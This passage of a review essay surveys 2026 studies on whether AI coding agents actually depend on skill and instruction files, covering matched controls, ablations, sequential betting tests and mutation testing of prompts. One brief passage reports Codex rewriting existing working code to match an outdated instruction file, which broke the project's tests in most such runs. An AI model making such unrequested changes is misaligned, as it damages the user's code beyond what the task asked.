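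Compliance still does not show dependence, because an agent may take the listed steps without having read them. Han, Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping any requirement that a strong model met from the task prompt alone. But their results imply that agents still met many of the remaining requirements without opening the skill. For Kimi-K2.6 in Claude Code, let x be its compliance in the runs where it did not open the skill. Its overall compliance is the weighted average of the two groups:

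44.7 = 0.337 × 57.6 + 0.663 × x.

This gives x ≈ 38%. In Codex, the same calculation gives about 39% for Kimi-K2.6 and about 35% for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1. Some of these steps may have been common practice for that model, or the files in the task may have suggested them. The scoring can also be wrong, since a language model judges some of the requirements.

Kimi-K2.6 decided when to open the skill, so the gap of about 20 points between 38% and 57.6% does not measure the effect of reading it. A fairer comparison would score compliance on the same tasks with the skill library switched off. Han, Xu and colleagues ran such a baseline for 779 runs in which an agent had opened the skill, but they used it to compare task completion. Also scoring the baseline runs against the skill's requirements would show how many of the steps depended on the skill.

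In that comparison, agents completed less of the task than the baseline when their combined skill-use score was below about 0.5, and more when it was above. Han, Xu and colleagues conclude that following part of a procedure can be worse than having no procedure. The pattern could also arise because agents that get stuck for unrelated reasons tend to score badly on both skill use and task completion.

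Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, compared the contents of skills with agents' logs and final results. They found that agents skip some instructions, adapt others and add steps that the skill lacks. They also ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B in three harnesses each. On 37% of tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, but the logs suggest that some happen because an agent struggles to carry out a recommended procedure and would do better with its own.

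Compliance is much better evidence that an agent depends on a file when the file's instruction conflicts with what the agent would otherwise do. An outdated instruction file creates such a conflict because the existing code points to one choice and the file to another. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md by stating that its instructions override default behavior, while the model receives the existing code only as tool output.

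*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated file in about 90% of choices. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, so the agents' choices depended on the text. Codex also rewrote existing code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

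## Replacing the file with unrelated text of the same length

When an agent follows an outdated rule, the effect is easy to see because the rule conflicts with the existing code. Most skill files contain few such conflicts, so some testers use a matched control, which keeps the file's length and layout but replaces its advice with unrelated text, much as Webson and Pavlick replaced a prompt's instruction with a remark about fish stock. If the agent succeeds as often with the control as with the real file, the file's advice did not raise its success rate on those tasks.

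### Generated skills and office supplies

In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Wei-Jung Huang used such a control on 56 tasks, 14 for each of four kinds of work: table cleaning, SQL queries, statistical analysis and structured reporting. A coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each kind of work, and nobody edited the skills. Huang put the whole skill into the prompt, the model gave a single answer, and a script marked it pass or fail.

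Huang tested nine model configurations, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. Each skill has a short note on when to apply it, a core procedure, worked examples and reference notes. The main experiment compared the full skill with no skill and with three versions that lacked some of these sections. Huang ran each of the 56 tasks three times per condition and model configuration, for a total of 7,560 runs in the main experiment and another 1,512 in the office-supply control. The table gives pass rates, counting a task as passed if at least two of the three runs passed.

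| Text added to the task | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Full skill | 67.5% |
| Core procedure only | 67.5% |
| Core procedure and worked examples | 68.5% |
| Core procedure and reference notes | 67.3% |
| Office-supply skill of equal length | 66.9% |

The full skill beat the office-supply text by 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to +3.4. It produced 26 helpful flips and 23 harmful ones relative to the control. The two texts were equally useful under an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, though the full skill could still have a true benefit of one to three points. Deleting sections also made no clear difference. The full skill made the prompts about 4.5 times as long.

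The results for cleaning tables are harder to explain. Models passed 72 of the 126 combinations of task and configuration without a skill, but only 64 with the full skill. The study suggests that general advice in the skills conflicted with the tasks. In one case, the task required filling in missing ages with the median, while the skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value. The model followed the task and passed when the prompt contained only the core procedure, but followed the notes and failed when they were added.

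But the office-supply text, which has nothing to do with missing ages, also lowered the count, to 66. The extra text could therefore explain most of the drop, and with numbers this small, chance could explain all of it. The case of the missing ages still suggests that a model sometimes takes a detail from a file even when the file has no measurable effect on average success.

Huang also added a sentence telling the model to put the task ahead of the skill. With this sentence, 12 of the 23 combinations that had passed without a skill but failed with the full skill passed again. It also caused new failures, mostly in answer format, and the overall pass rate was 68.7%.

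These results apply only to machine-written skills that each cover a whole kind of work, used by models that could not run code or revise their answers. There was also no positive control, such as an expert's skill known to help, so it is unclear whether these tasks could show the benefit of a good skill. Many probably could not, since 28 of the 56 had a success rate above 80% without any skill. On the 17 tasks between 30% and 80%, the full skill scored 2.6 points lower than no skill, but the interval, from −11.1 to +5.2, is too wide to rule out a useful benefit.

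### Skills for the wrong web project

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, used a matched control with 31 public web-development skills written by other people. They tested the skills on 50 projects, each a chain of 20 tasks in which later tasks build on earlier ones. They judged by hand which skills suited which projects, which gave 117 skill-project pairs. They ran each pair three times with no skill, with the suitable skill, and with an unsuitable skill within 5% of the suitable one's length. The harness put the main skill file into the prompt each time.

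The agent had two attempts at each task. The table shows percentage-point changes in the share of tasks it solved. The first column of changes is the sum of the other two.

| Model | Suitable skill against none | Unsuitable skill against none | Suitable skill against unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
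| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

For Sonnet 4 and Qwen, an unsuitable control skill of the same length caused most or all of the harm that the original skill did. Yang and Fan conclude that length distracts these two models, while the content of the skills misleads GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. Without the control, the results would suggest that the skills contained bad advice.

The second half of that conclusion is weaker. The content losses for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek are only slightly larger than Sonnet's 0.9 points, which chance could explain, and Sonnet's overall score varied by about 4 points between repeats of the same condition. The control was also another web-development skill, so some of what Yang and Fan call a length effect could come from advice meant for a different framework.

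The skill's content could matter a great deal in individual projects. In one project, a widget that refreshes a page when the user pulls it down, Sonnet solved no tasks in any run without a skill, because it began by creating an empty element that the test counted as invisible. One skill includes the advice that page elements need both text and explicit visibility settings. With that skill, Sonnet added both, and the project's success rate rose to 18%. With the unsuitable skill, the rate stayed at zero. Yang and Fan picked this case as an illustration, so it is little evidence of how often such gains occur.

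They also report that, depending on the model, 60% to 95% of the pairs that gained from the suitable skill also did better with it than with the unsuitable one. These shares are probably too high. A pair enters this group partly because its runs with the suitable skill went well by chance, and the comparison with the unsuitable skill uses those same runs.

### Tasks whose rules appear only in the skill

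A matched control should do much worse than the real skill when success depends on a fact the model cannot work out. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, built two sets of such tasks. In the first, the model reads a web server's log, names the client with the most server errors and gives the number of errors. Contrary to convention, the first field in these logs names the machine that wrote the line instead of the client, and status code 599 means the client disconnected. Reading the logs in the usual way gives the wrong answer for 95% of them.

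The second set uses lists of orders in which a channel code marks internal test orders, which do not count as revenue. The code affects the answer in about half the lists. For each set, Chettupalli and Dingari wrote a skill that explains the conventions and a control of similar length that does not. For the logs, the control gives general advice on reading logs.

The tests ran in November 2026 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight Nvidia model. The table has two columns for runs without a file because each text has its own paired set.

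| Tasks and model | Passed with control | Passed without it | Passed with real skill | Passed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, Haiku 5.5 | 12 of 209 | 11 of 209 | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Logs, Nemotron 3.5 | 12 of 232 | 10 of 232 | 29 of 29 | 1 of 29 |
| Orders, Haiku 5.5 | 98 of 209 | 97 of 209 | 52 of 52 | 26 of 52 |
| Orders, Nemotron 3.5 | 91 of 168 | 92 of 168 | 50 of 50 | 24 of 50 |

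In the data-science test, replacing the skills with office-supply advice had almost no effect on performance because the skills mostly covered things the models already knew or could read in the task. The result was the reverse for the order tasks because the models lacked one specific fact, which the skill supplied. Without it, they passed about half of the tasks, roughly the share in which the channel code makes no difference. The skill let them pass the rest.

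The models also followed false conventions. In 26 pairs of runs, a skill with a plausible but wrong pricing rule cut Haiku's passes on the orders from 10 to 1.

The publishing skill contains both steps a model would take without it and in-house rules. An agent given text about ordering printer paper instead should still run the tests but no longer follow the changelog format.

### A test that can stop early

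The number of runs in the table varies because Chettupalli and Dingari stopped each test once they had enough evidence. Their method treats each pair of runs as a bet that the skill helps. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money. Let D be +1 for a helpful flip, −1 for a harmful flip and 0 if both runs have the same result. After n pairs, the tester has

W = (1 + λ₁D₁/2) × (1 + λ₂D₂/2) × … × (1 + λₙDₙ/2),

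where λ is the size of each bet, which the tester sets before seeing the result. With λ = 0.5, a helpful flip multiplies the money by 1.25 and a harmful flip multiplies it by 0.75.

If the skill has no effect, the two kinds of flip are equally likely and the bet is fair. Someone who starts with one unit and makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 units, however long the betting goes on. So the tester can check after every pair whether the total has reached 20, and approve the skill if it has, with at most a 5% risk of approving a skill that has no effect. At λ = 0.5, this takes 14 helpful flips in a row. A version that mixes bets of several sizes needs seven. A second bet, placed against the skill, ends the test when the benefit is very probably below 5 points.

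Repeating an ordinary significance test after every pair of runs is much less safe than using a betting test. In simulations, a t-test used this way approved useless skills 20.0% to 34.5% of the time, while the betting tests did so less than 3.5% of the time. The betting tests' guarantee also requires running the agent with and without the skill side by side. When the simulated runs without the skill came from an older, weaker version of the model, every method approved useless skills at least 65% of the time.

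Early stopping exaggerates the benefit, because the test tends to end when chance has raised the skill's results. When the true benefit was 5 points, the average estimate at approval was 67% too high. The live tests also required more than 20 units, about 46 for the first skill in each series, because a registry tests many skills and authors can resubmit rejected ones.

### General advice that changed the graded behavior

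Chettupalli and Dingari then tested three published skills, comparing each with a control that gave general advice on the same activity. One skill sets out the Associated Press's house style. The model turns a reporter's notes into a short news item and passes only if every graded detail, such as dates, ages and sums of money, follows the skill's rules. The control gives general advice on news writing, fact-checking and corrections, but includes none of the graded rules.

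The control still raised Haiku's passes from 1 to 9 in 44 items and Nemotron's from 0 to 8 in 68, enough to meet the test's criteria for approval on both models. The real skill raised passes more, from 1 to 11 in 13 items with Haiku and from 1 to 11 in 16 with Nemotron.

The effect also shows up in single rules. The graded style calls for "over" in place of "more than". Haiku made that change in 12 of the 31 items that needed it with the general advice, and in none without it. It wrote sums of money in the required form in 10 of 26 items with the advice, and in none without it. Nemotron showed the same two changes.

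Chettupalli and Dingari think that the advice presented the task as newsroom work and that both models then applied conventions they already knew. The paired runs show that the text changed the behavior, but they don't show why. The control's name, "newsroom-craft", may have contributed. The controls for the other two published skills, on commit messages and academic references, kept the real skill's name, and neither clearly helped. With Haiku, passes fell from 15 to 11 of 162 commit messages and from 65 to 57 of 69 references.

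In the news test, adding the general advice changed how the models wrote "over" and sums of money, though the advice contains no rule about either. A file can therefore affect an agent's behavior in ways its text does not mention, so someone reading a skill store may not be able to predict all of a file's effects.

### Random rules for coding agents

Something similar may explain why Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found that randomly chosen rules helped a coding agent as much as rules curated by experts. According to the first version of the paper, *Do Agent Rules Shape or Distort?*, they collected 679 instruction files with 25,532 rules from GitHub and ran one agent more than 5,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. Rules raised its success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points. The revised version reports a gain of 13.8 points for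 both random and curated rules on a subset of tasks chosen to reveal differences between setups.

A random rule from a coding project is still advice about coding, so it is closer to the general advice on news writing than to the office-supply text. The result suggests that it hardly mattered which coding rules the agent received, but an equally long text about printer paper might have done worse.

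Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) notes in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* that when Zhang and colleagues tested rules one at a time, only explicit prohibitions improved performance. Success on SWE-bench depends on whether the code fixes the issue, so an agent could follow a curated rule about naming variables every time without solving any more issues.

The gains are also much larger than the 2.4 points that Gloaguen and colleagues found for developers' instruction files. Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks, since leaving out tasks the agent always or never solves makes the measured effect larger.

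### Choosing a control

Chettupalli and Dingari draw a rule from the news result. A control that is meant to have no useful content has to come from an unrelated activity, while a control from the same activity tests whether the specific rules add anything to general advice. Simple arithmetic shows why the two give different answers. Let p be the success rate with no file, u with an unrelated text, s with general advice on the same activity, and f with the real file. Then

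f − p = (u − p) + (s − u) + (f − s).

The first term is the effect of adding any text of that length and format. The second is the effect of general advice about the activity, including reminders of things the model already knows. The last is the effect of the file's specific instructions.

Suppose the agent publishes a correct release in 40% of runs with no file, 38% with the printer-paper text, 55% with general advice about careful releases and 70% with the publishing skill. The skill adds 30 points over no file, 32 over the printer-paper text and 15 over the general advice. An owner deciding whether to keep the skill may care most about the 30 points. A supervisor who wants to predict the agent's behavior from the written steps should look at the 15 points, because the rest of the gain would remain if someone replaced those steps with general advice.

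A tester who can run only one control should choose it based on the question they want to answer. Replacing the file with unrelated text tests whether any of the file's relevant content matters. Replacing it with general advice is a stricter comparison, but if the agent performs equally well with either, the file may still be useful as a reminder.

Neither kind of control is sure to be neutral. In Chettupalli and Dingari's test on math problems, a control about general work habits lowered Haiku's success rate by 5.6 points and Nemotron's by 11.3. Three published math skills also lowered both models' scores. Haiku lost 5.0, 7.3 and 18.8 points with them, so two of the three did about as much harm as the control. A tester who compared the skills only with having no file might blame their math advice for harm that comes from adding almost any text.

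A text can also help for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. One skill in the same test contained deliberately wrong shortcuts, yet Nemotron scored 5.7 points higher with it over 600 pairs, a gain too small for the skill to pass the test. Without the skill, 35% of Nemotron's answers hit the length limit, compared with 1% with it. The skill included an instruction to trust short rules over long calculations, and the benefit of finishing more answers probably outweighed the harm from the wrong advice. Recording answer length along with success would help testers notice this kind of effect.

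The replacement text must match the real file's format and length and contain none of the rules that the tester will score. If the real file's name could cue the model about the task, the tester can keep the name to test the body alone, or change it to test the name and body together. Using several unrelated topics is better than using one, because a single topic may have its own effect on the results.

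The tester also has to put each text directly into the context. Otherwise, an agent that chooses skills by their descriptions will open the publishing skill and ignore the printer-paper skill. The test would then compare reading a skill with reading nothing, which is the comparison the control was supposed to improve on.

### Irrelevant skills outside controlled tests

Agents also come across irrelevant skills in ordinary use, because collections are large and searches are imperfect. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 216,938 skills. For about half of them, each claim has a matching quotation in a source document, and GPT-5.2 scored the skill for clarity, accuracy and how easily an agent could act on it. These checks can catch badly written or unsupported skills, but they cannot show whether a skill will help with a particular task more than an unrelated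 one would.

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents have to search for skills. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran each of 84 SkillsBench tasks three times per condition. The table shows the success rates in percent for four of the conditions.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
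| The task's own skills, with an order to load them | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| The task's own skills, loaded if the agent chose | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Five skills the agent found, with the task's own skills removed from the collection | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

When the collection no longer contained the skills written for the task, Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower than with no skills at all. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead an agent, and that weaker models are more likely to be affected. An effect in this direction is plausible, but with 252 runs per condition, Kimi's drop equals about five runs and Qwen's about two. Chance could easily produce differences this small.

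Opus may also have avoided harm by not opening the skills. In that condition it loaded a skill in only 16% of its runs, so the result is weak evidence of how well it ignores bad advice that it has read. The three models used different harnesses as well, and each did its own searching.

The experiment has no matched control, and many of the skills were probably related to the task because they were the best matches the agents could find. The experiment is therefore better evidence about finding skills than about the effect of irrelevant text. Even when the task's own skills were in the collection, the best search method put only 65.5% of them among its first five results. Opus's success rate was 40.1% in that condition, compared with 51.2% when it received those skills directly.

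Liu and colleagues recovered some of the lost performance by having the agent explore the task and adapt the skills it had found. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which does not come with skills, finding skills and rewriting them this way raised Opus's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. The agent may have gained from the skills' content or from the extra time it spent studying the task. To separate the two, a tester could give the agent unrelated skills and let it spend the same effort adapting them.

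## Deleting, rewriting and reordering parts of a file

A matched control replaces all of a file's advice at once, so it can't show which parts matter. To find out, testers delete some parts, reword the text, or change its order. In Huang's data-science study, deleting whole sections made no clear difference, but the complete skills had no measurable benefit either. Deleting parts is more informative when the complete file has a large effect.

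### Keeping the headers and deleting the procedure

In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) tested a coding skill based on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a theory should be judged by how well it survives serious attempts to refute it. The skill tells the model to treat its program as a conjecture, design tests likely to expose any mistake, rate the severity of each test, and revise the program before answering. İşcan made the hypotheses and success thresholds public before collecting the data.

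The versions include progressively more of the skill. The first has no skill, and the next has only the skill's section headers. Later versions add a numbered procedure, then a formula for severity, and finally the rest of the skill. A control of similar length gives general programming advice without Popper's ideas.

İşcan ran the programs from four of these versions against HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems with an average of about 764 tests each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one answer to each of 163 problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model, gave eight answers to each of 164 problems and was counted as solving a problem if any of the eight passed.

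| Version | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Headers only | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Full skill | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Matched control | 96.9% | 54.3% |

Sonnet solved nearly all the problems without the skill and one more with the full skill. In a pilot with only seven problems, its score was 14 percentage points higher with the skill, which is also a difference of one problem.

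The small model had much more room to improve. With the full skill, it solved 43 problems it had failed without the skill and failed 7 it had solved, a far larger imbalance than chance would explain. But it solved 93 problems with either the full skill or the headers alone, and each version solved 12 that the other didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.1 to +6.1 points, so the procedure could still help or hurt modestly.

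Both versions contain the same headers, so this comparison removes the effect of giving the model a template. But it measures the combined effect of everything under the headers: the steps, the formula, Popper's vocabulary and several thousand extra tokens. Harm from the extra length could cancel out a benefit from the steps. The matched control makes that less likely, since it scored only 2.4 points below the full skill, but the interval for that difference reaches +9.2 points.

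It is also unclear why the headers helped. The headers-only version specifies the output format, and the test software counts an answer as a failure if it can't find the required function. Some of the 22-point gain may therefore come from formatting the software could read rather than from better code. The small model's first answer passed 5.5% of the time with no skill and 37.2% with the full skill, a jump large enough to make a formatting problem plausible. İşcan plans to sort the failures by type, which would help show how much formatting mattered. First-answer results for the headers and the control would also help, because a user normally gets one answer.

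İşcan points out that the skill also names severe tests without running them. An agent that can run its own tests might benefit more from the procedure.

A tester who relied on Sonnet's grades would have credited the skill's content with a benefit that the program tests did not show. On Sonnet's 20-point scale, the average grade rose from 4.6 with no skill to 9.1 with headers, 13.2 with the numbered procedure and 14.4 with the full skill. However, Sonnet also gave 10 points to a text that contained the severity labels but no code or procedure.

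Truncation could also have spoiled the comparison. The full skill takes about 4,900 tokens, and one way of running the small model silently cuts prompts off at 2,048. İşcan ran the model a different way, but anyone comparing long and short versions of a file should check that the whole text reaches the model.

### Repair prompts with the errors taken out

In a second preregistered study, İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tested prompts that ask a small model to repair a failed program. Such prompts usually include details of what went wrong. The main test used 40 difficult programming tasks and four versions of the prompt:

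- Real errors, chosen by a controller that learned from results during the run.
- The same controller without that learning.
- The same task and layout, with the error details replaced by text without content.
- Errors from a different task.

The model answered each task four times with each version. İşcan would credit the error content only if the first version solved at least three more tasks than the second and at least five more than each of the other two. The first version solved 10 tasks, and the version without error content solved 12.

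İşcan also trained the error information into the model's weights, using 1,964 examples. The trained and untrained models each solved 8 tasks, while a model trained on examples with the errors shuffled between tasks solved 10.

These results don't show that real and empty error reports are equally useful. İşcan did not test equivalence, and with 40 tasks the five-task threshold equals 12.5 percentage points. The scores also come from the tests used for screening. İşcan reserved a second, hidden set for prompts that passed the screen, but none passed.

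This failure probably has a different cause from that of the Popperian procedure. A model may already have learned general advice about testing, but the error its last program produced has to be supplied. These small models apparently couldn't use the error to fix the program. In Chettupalli and Dingari's tests, by contrast, more capable models went from almost no correct answers to all correct once a skill explained an unusual log format. So when a text doesn't help, it can be because the text is redundant or because the model is too weak to use it.

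İşcan's first version of the empty prompt removed the task description along with the errors, so almost any real prompt would have beaten it. A pilot exposed this flaw before the main run.

### The same content in a different style

If a skill's content matters more than its presentation, rewriting the skill should have little effect on how often agents succeed. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* tests this on 30 SkillsBench tasks, with five runs per version and model. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded.

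| Skill version | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| General principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Procedure | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Procedure with one worked example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Every version raised success by 18 to 36 points, and the differences between the rewrites were much smaller. Checklists did 0.7 points better than principles with GPT-5.5 and 6.7 points worse with DeepSeek. Adding a worked example gained about one point. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points.

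GPT-5.5 scored 5 to 9 points lower with each of the four rewrites than with the original skills. The rewriting may have removed useful emphasis or reminders. But all four comparisons use the same 150 runs with the original skills, so chance high scores in those runs could explain all four drops.

### One file or several

*SkillJuror* tests whether it helps to split a skill into a short main file and supporting files that the agent opens when needed. For each of 82 SkillsBench tasks, a model first put the whole skill into one file, then divided that file into several. Automated checks and human review looked for lost or changed content. GPT-5.4 in Codex then attempted each task five times with each version.

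Agents passed 119 of 410 runs with no skill, 172 with the single file and 189 with the split version. The split version's gain over the single file was 17 passes, or 4.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 6.0 points. It did better than the single file on 23 tasks and worse on 15, with 44 ties. A fair coin tossed 38 times would split at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time, so the evidence that splitting the file raises the success rate is weak.

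The agents' behavior changed more clearly. They used an average of 3.85 different skill resources per run with the split version and 1.18 with the single file. Much of this increase is automatic, since the split version has more files to open. A fairer measure is the share of resource openings that led to visible work, such as writing code or checking a result. This share rose from 76.0% to 84.6%, according to a language model that judged the logs. The share of skill-related steps that fell in the last third of a run also rose, from 8.5% to 15.5%.

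The extra reading helped most when the agent could act on it and check the result. When the task was to reproduce the code for a training method, the agent failed all five runs with the single file and passed all five with the split version, which included a supporting file that pointed it to a test it could run while working. When the task was to find a planet's orbital period, the agent consulted several supporting files but still missed the required numerical answer.

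### The order of several skills

Some tasks need several skills, and the agent has to decide which to use first. Cheng and colleagues tested whether instructions about this help, on 41 SkillsBench tasks that each come with at least three skills. The agents had the same skills in every condition except the one with none. In the first condition with skills, they were told only to consult them. In the others, they also received one of three plans written by the researchers:

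- A sequence gives the order in which to use the skills.
- A stage plan divides the work into stages, each with a goal.
- A dependency graph specifies what each use of a skill needs and which intermediate result it should pass on.

| Model and harness | No skills | No plan | Sequence | Stage plan | Dependency graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 44.7% | 52.0% | 52.9% | 55.3% | 58.5% |
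| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 35.0% | 39.8% | 48.0% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 11.4% | 21.1% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 27.6% |

Each percentage is based on 123 runs. Compared with no plan, a sequence added 1 successful run for GPT-5.5, 1 for Qwen and 10 for DeepSeek. The dependency graph added more in total, with 8 for GPT-5.5, 14 for Qwen and 8 for DeepSeek.

In one task, the agent had to extract dates and totals from pictures of receipts and put them in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the dependency graph and failed all three under each of the other conditions with skills. The graph included an instruction to save the text read from each receipt. In one successful run, the agent went back to that text, corrected the extracted fields and rebuilt the spreadsheet.

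This advantage probably comes more from the saved results than from the order. The plans also add advice specific to the task, and there was no control plan of equal length. No condition gave the skills in a wrong order, so the experiment can't show whether agents would have followed one.

### The position of a rule in an instruction file

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) studied a single rule in CLAUDE.md across 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The rule required the agent to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some used Opus 4.6 or 4.7.

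This rule is a good test of dependence because an agent has no other reason to write the comment. In the baseline runs, which didn't include the file, none of the 1,669 functions contained it. With the rule at the top of a 250-line file, Sonnet included the comment in 67.7% of functions on the main project, so its behavior clearly depended on the text.

McMillan then varied the rest of the file and the files around it. The table shows the share of functions that began with the comment.

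| What changed | Results |
|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with two further files as well | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md: absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect. There is fairly strong evidence that length and contradiction made little difference, but the study can't rule out effects smaller than about 6 points for position and the number of files.

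*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested agents with a file containing a rule that clashed with the instruction to do exactly what the task asked. The rule banned ordinary comments inside functions. Three agents followed the task, but Codex followed the rule, and its hidden-test score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The result may not extend to other conflicts.

The coding task mattered more than the file's structure. Sonnet included the comment in 84.4% of functions when it built a button, but in only 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar.

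Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. On average, each additional function lowered the odds of including the comment by about 5.6%. An agent that started at 75% compliance would be at about 63% ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. Compliance fell most steeply in the component files for an analytics page, from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth. It stayed high throughout in files for whole pages and layouts.

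McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, a short test could overstate how reliably an agent follows a rule, so a test of the publishing skill should include several changelog entries spread over a long session.

### A test for the order of steps

McMillan moved one rule to different positions within unrelated text, and Cheng and colleagues arranged whole skills. None of these studies shuffles the steps inside a skill file. The closest experiments shuffle an agent's stored records of past work, which are not instructions for the next task.

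The publishing skill shows how such a test could work. The tag should come last so that the tagged code includes the new version number and changelog entry. Those two can be updated in either order without affecting the finished release.

A tester could therefore compare the original with two altered versions. The tester should renumber the steps in both altered versions to match their new order, so that the old numbers don't reveal the change.

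| Version | Order of steps | If the agent follows the file's order | If the agent uses its own order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tests, version, changelog, tag | A correct release | A correct release if the tag comes last |
| Harmless swap | Tests, changelog, version, tag | A correct release, with the changelog written first | A correct release, with the agent's usual order |
| Harmful shuffle | Tag, tests, version, changelog | A tag on the old code | A correct release if the tag comes last |

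The harmless swap shows whether the agent follows the file's order when nothing else favors either order. Success rates don't measure this, so the tester has to read the order from the logs. If the agent changes the version number first in 36 of 40 runs with the original file and 8 of 40 with the swapped one, its order clearly depends on the file. If the counts are 36 and 34, it is probably using its own default order.

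The harmful shuffle tests whether the agent will follow a bad order. If the agent leaves the tag until last, it has either ignored the file's order or recognized the problem. It might also tag the old code and move the tag later, which would be visible only in the log.

To test the first step, the tester also needs a task in which the package has a failing test, because when every test passes, running them before or after tagging gives the same release. With a failing test, an agent that follows the original order will stop before tagging, while one that tags first will already have marked a broken version for release.

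### Changing one instruction and checking the tests

Programmers use mutation testing to find gaps in their tests. They put a small fault into a program and see whether any test fails. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, applies the method to an agent's prompt:

1. A coding agent receives the finished prompt and a fault to introduce, such as letting a customer-support agent act without checking the customer's identity.
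2. It rewrites the prompt to produce that fault.
3. A separate check, called an activation probe, uses a case designed to trigger the fault and confirms that the behavior has changed. If five attempts fail, the fault does not count toward the score.
4. The ordinary tests run on the altered prompt. If at least one fails, the tests have caught the change. If all pass, the change has survived.

Rehan tried this on four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, which handled customer support, database questions, incident response and expense approval. The probe confirmed 87% of the faults. The tests for the agents' first versions missed two of the confirmed faults in at least one run. One fault made the database agent invent numbers, and the other made the incident agent not look up the official procedure. The tests for the next versions caught both.

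In both of these cases, the probe had already shown that changing the prompt changed the agent's behavior, but the tests did not detect the difference. When a change survives the tests, it is easy to conclude wrongly that the instruction does nothing.

The same could happen with the publishing skill. Suppose a tester replaces `~KM` with `#KM`, and a probe shows that the agent now writes the hash sign. The package's tests still pass because none of them checks the changelog. Someone who looked only at those tests would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the instruction.

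| Probe | Ordinary tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior changes | At least one fails | The agent depends on the instruction, and the tests cover it |
| Behavior changes | All pass | The agent depends on the instruction, but the tests miss the difference |
| No change | All pass | The instruction may be idle, or the probe may be too weak |

Rehan leaves unconfirmed faults out of the score, which makes sense when the aim is to judge the tests. For finding instructions that have no effect, though, those faults are the relevant cases. Even in these cases, the agent may keep its old behavior because another sentence repeats the rule. Deleting each sentence separately, and then both together, would show whether either is enough on its own.

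A random test failure can also be mistaken for a detected change. Rehan's support agent had a median of 47 ordinary tests in its first version. If each test had a 1% chance of failing at random, at least one would fail in about 38% of runs of the full set, even with the original prompt. Rehan recommends repeating each test 10 to 50 times before relying on an agent in production, but did not do so in these experiments. To attribute a failure to the altered instruction, a tester should run the original and altered prompts equally often and check that the same test fails more often with the altered one.

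## Corrupting the lessons an agent has stored from experience

Developers usually supply skill and instruction files, but some agents also reuse text stored from their own past tasks, as Claude Code does with its notes. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents depend on such stored experience by damaging it in several ways and comparing success rates.

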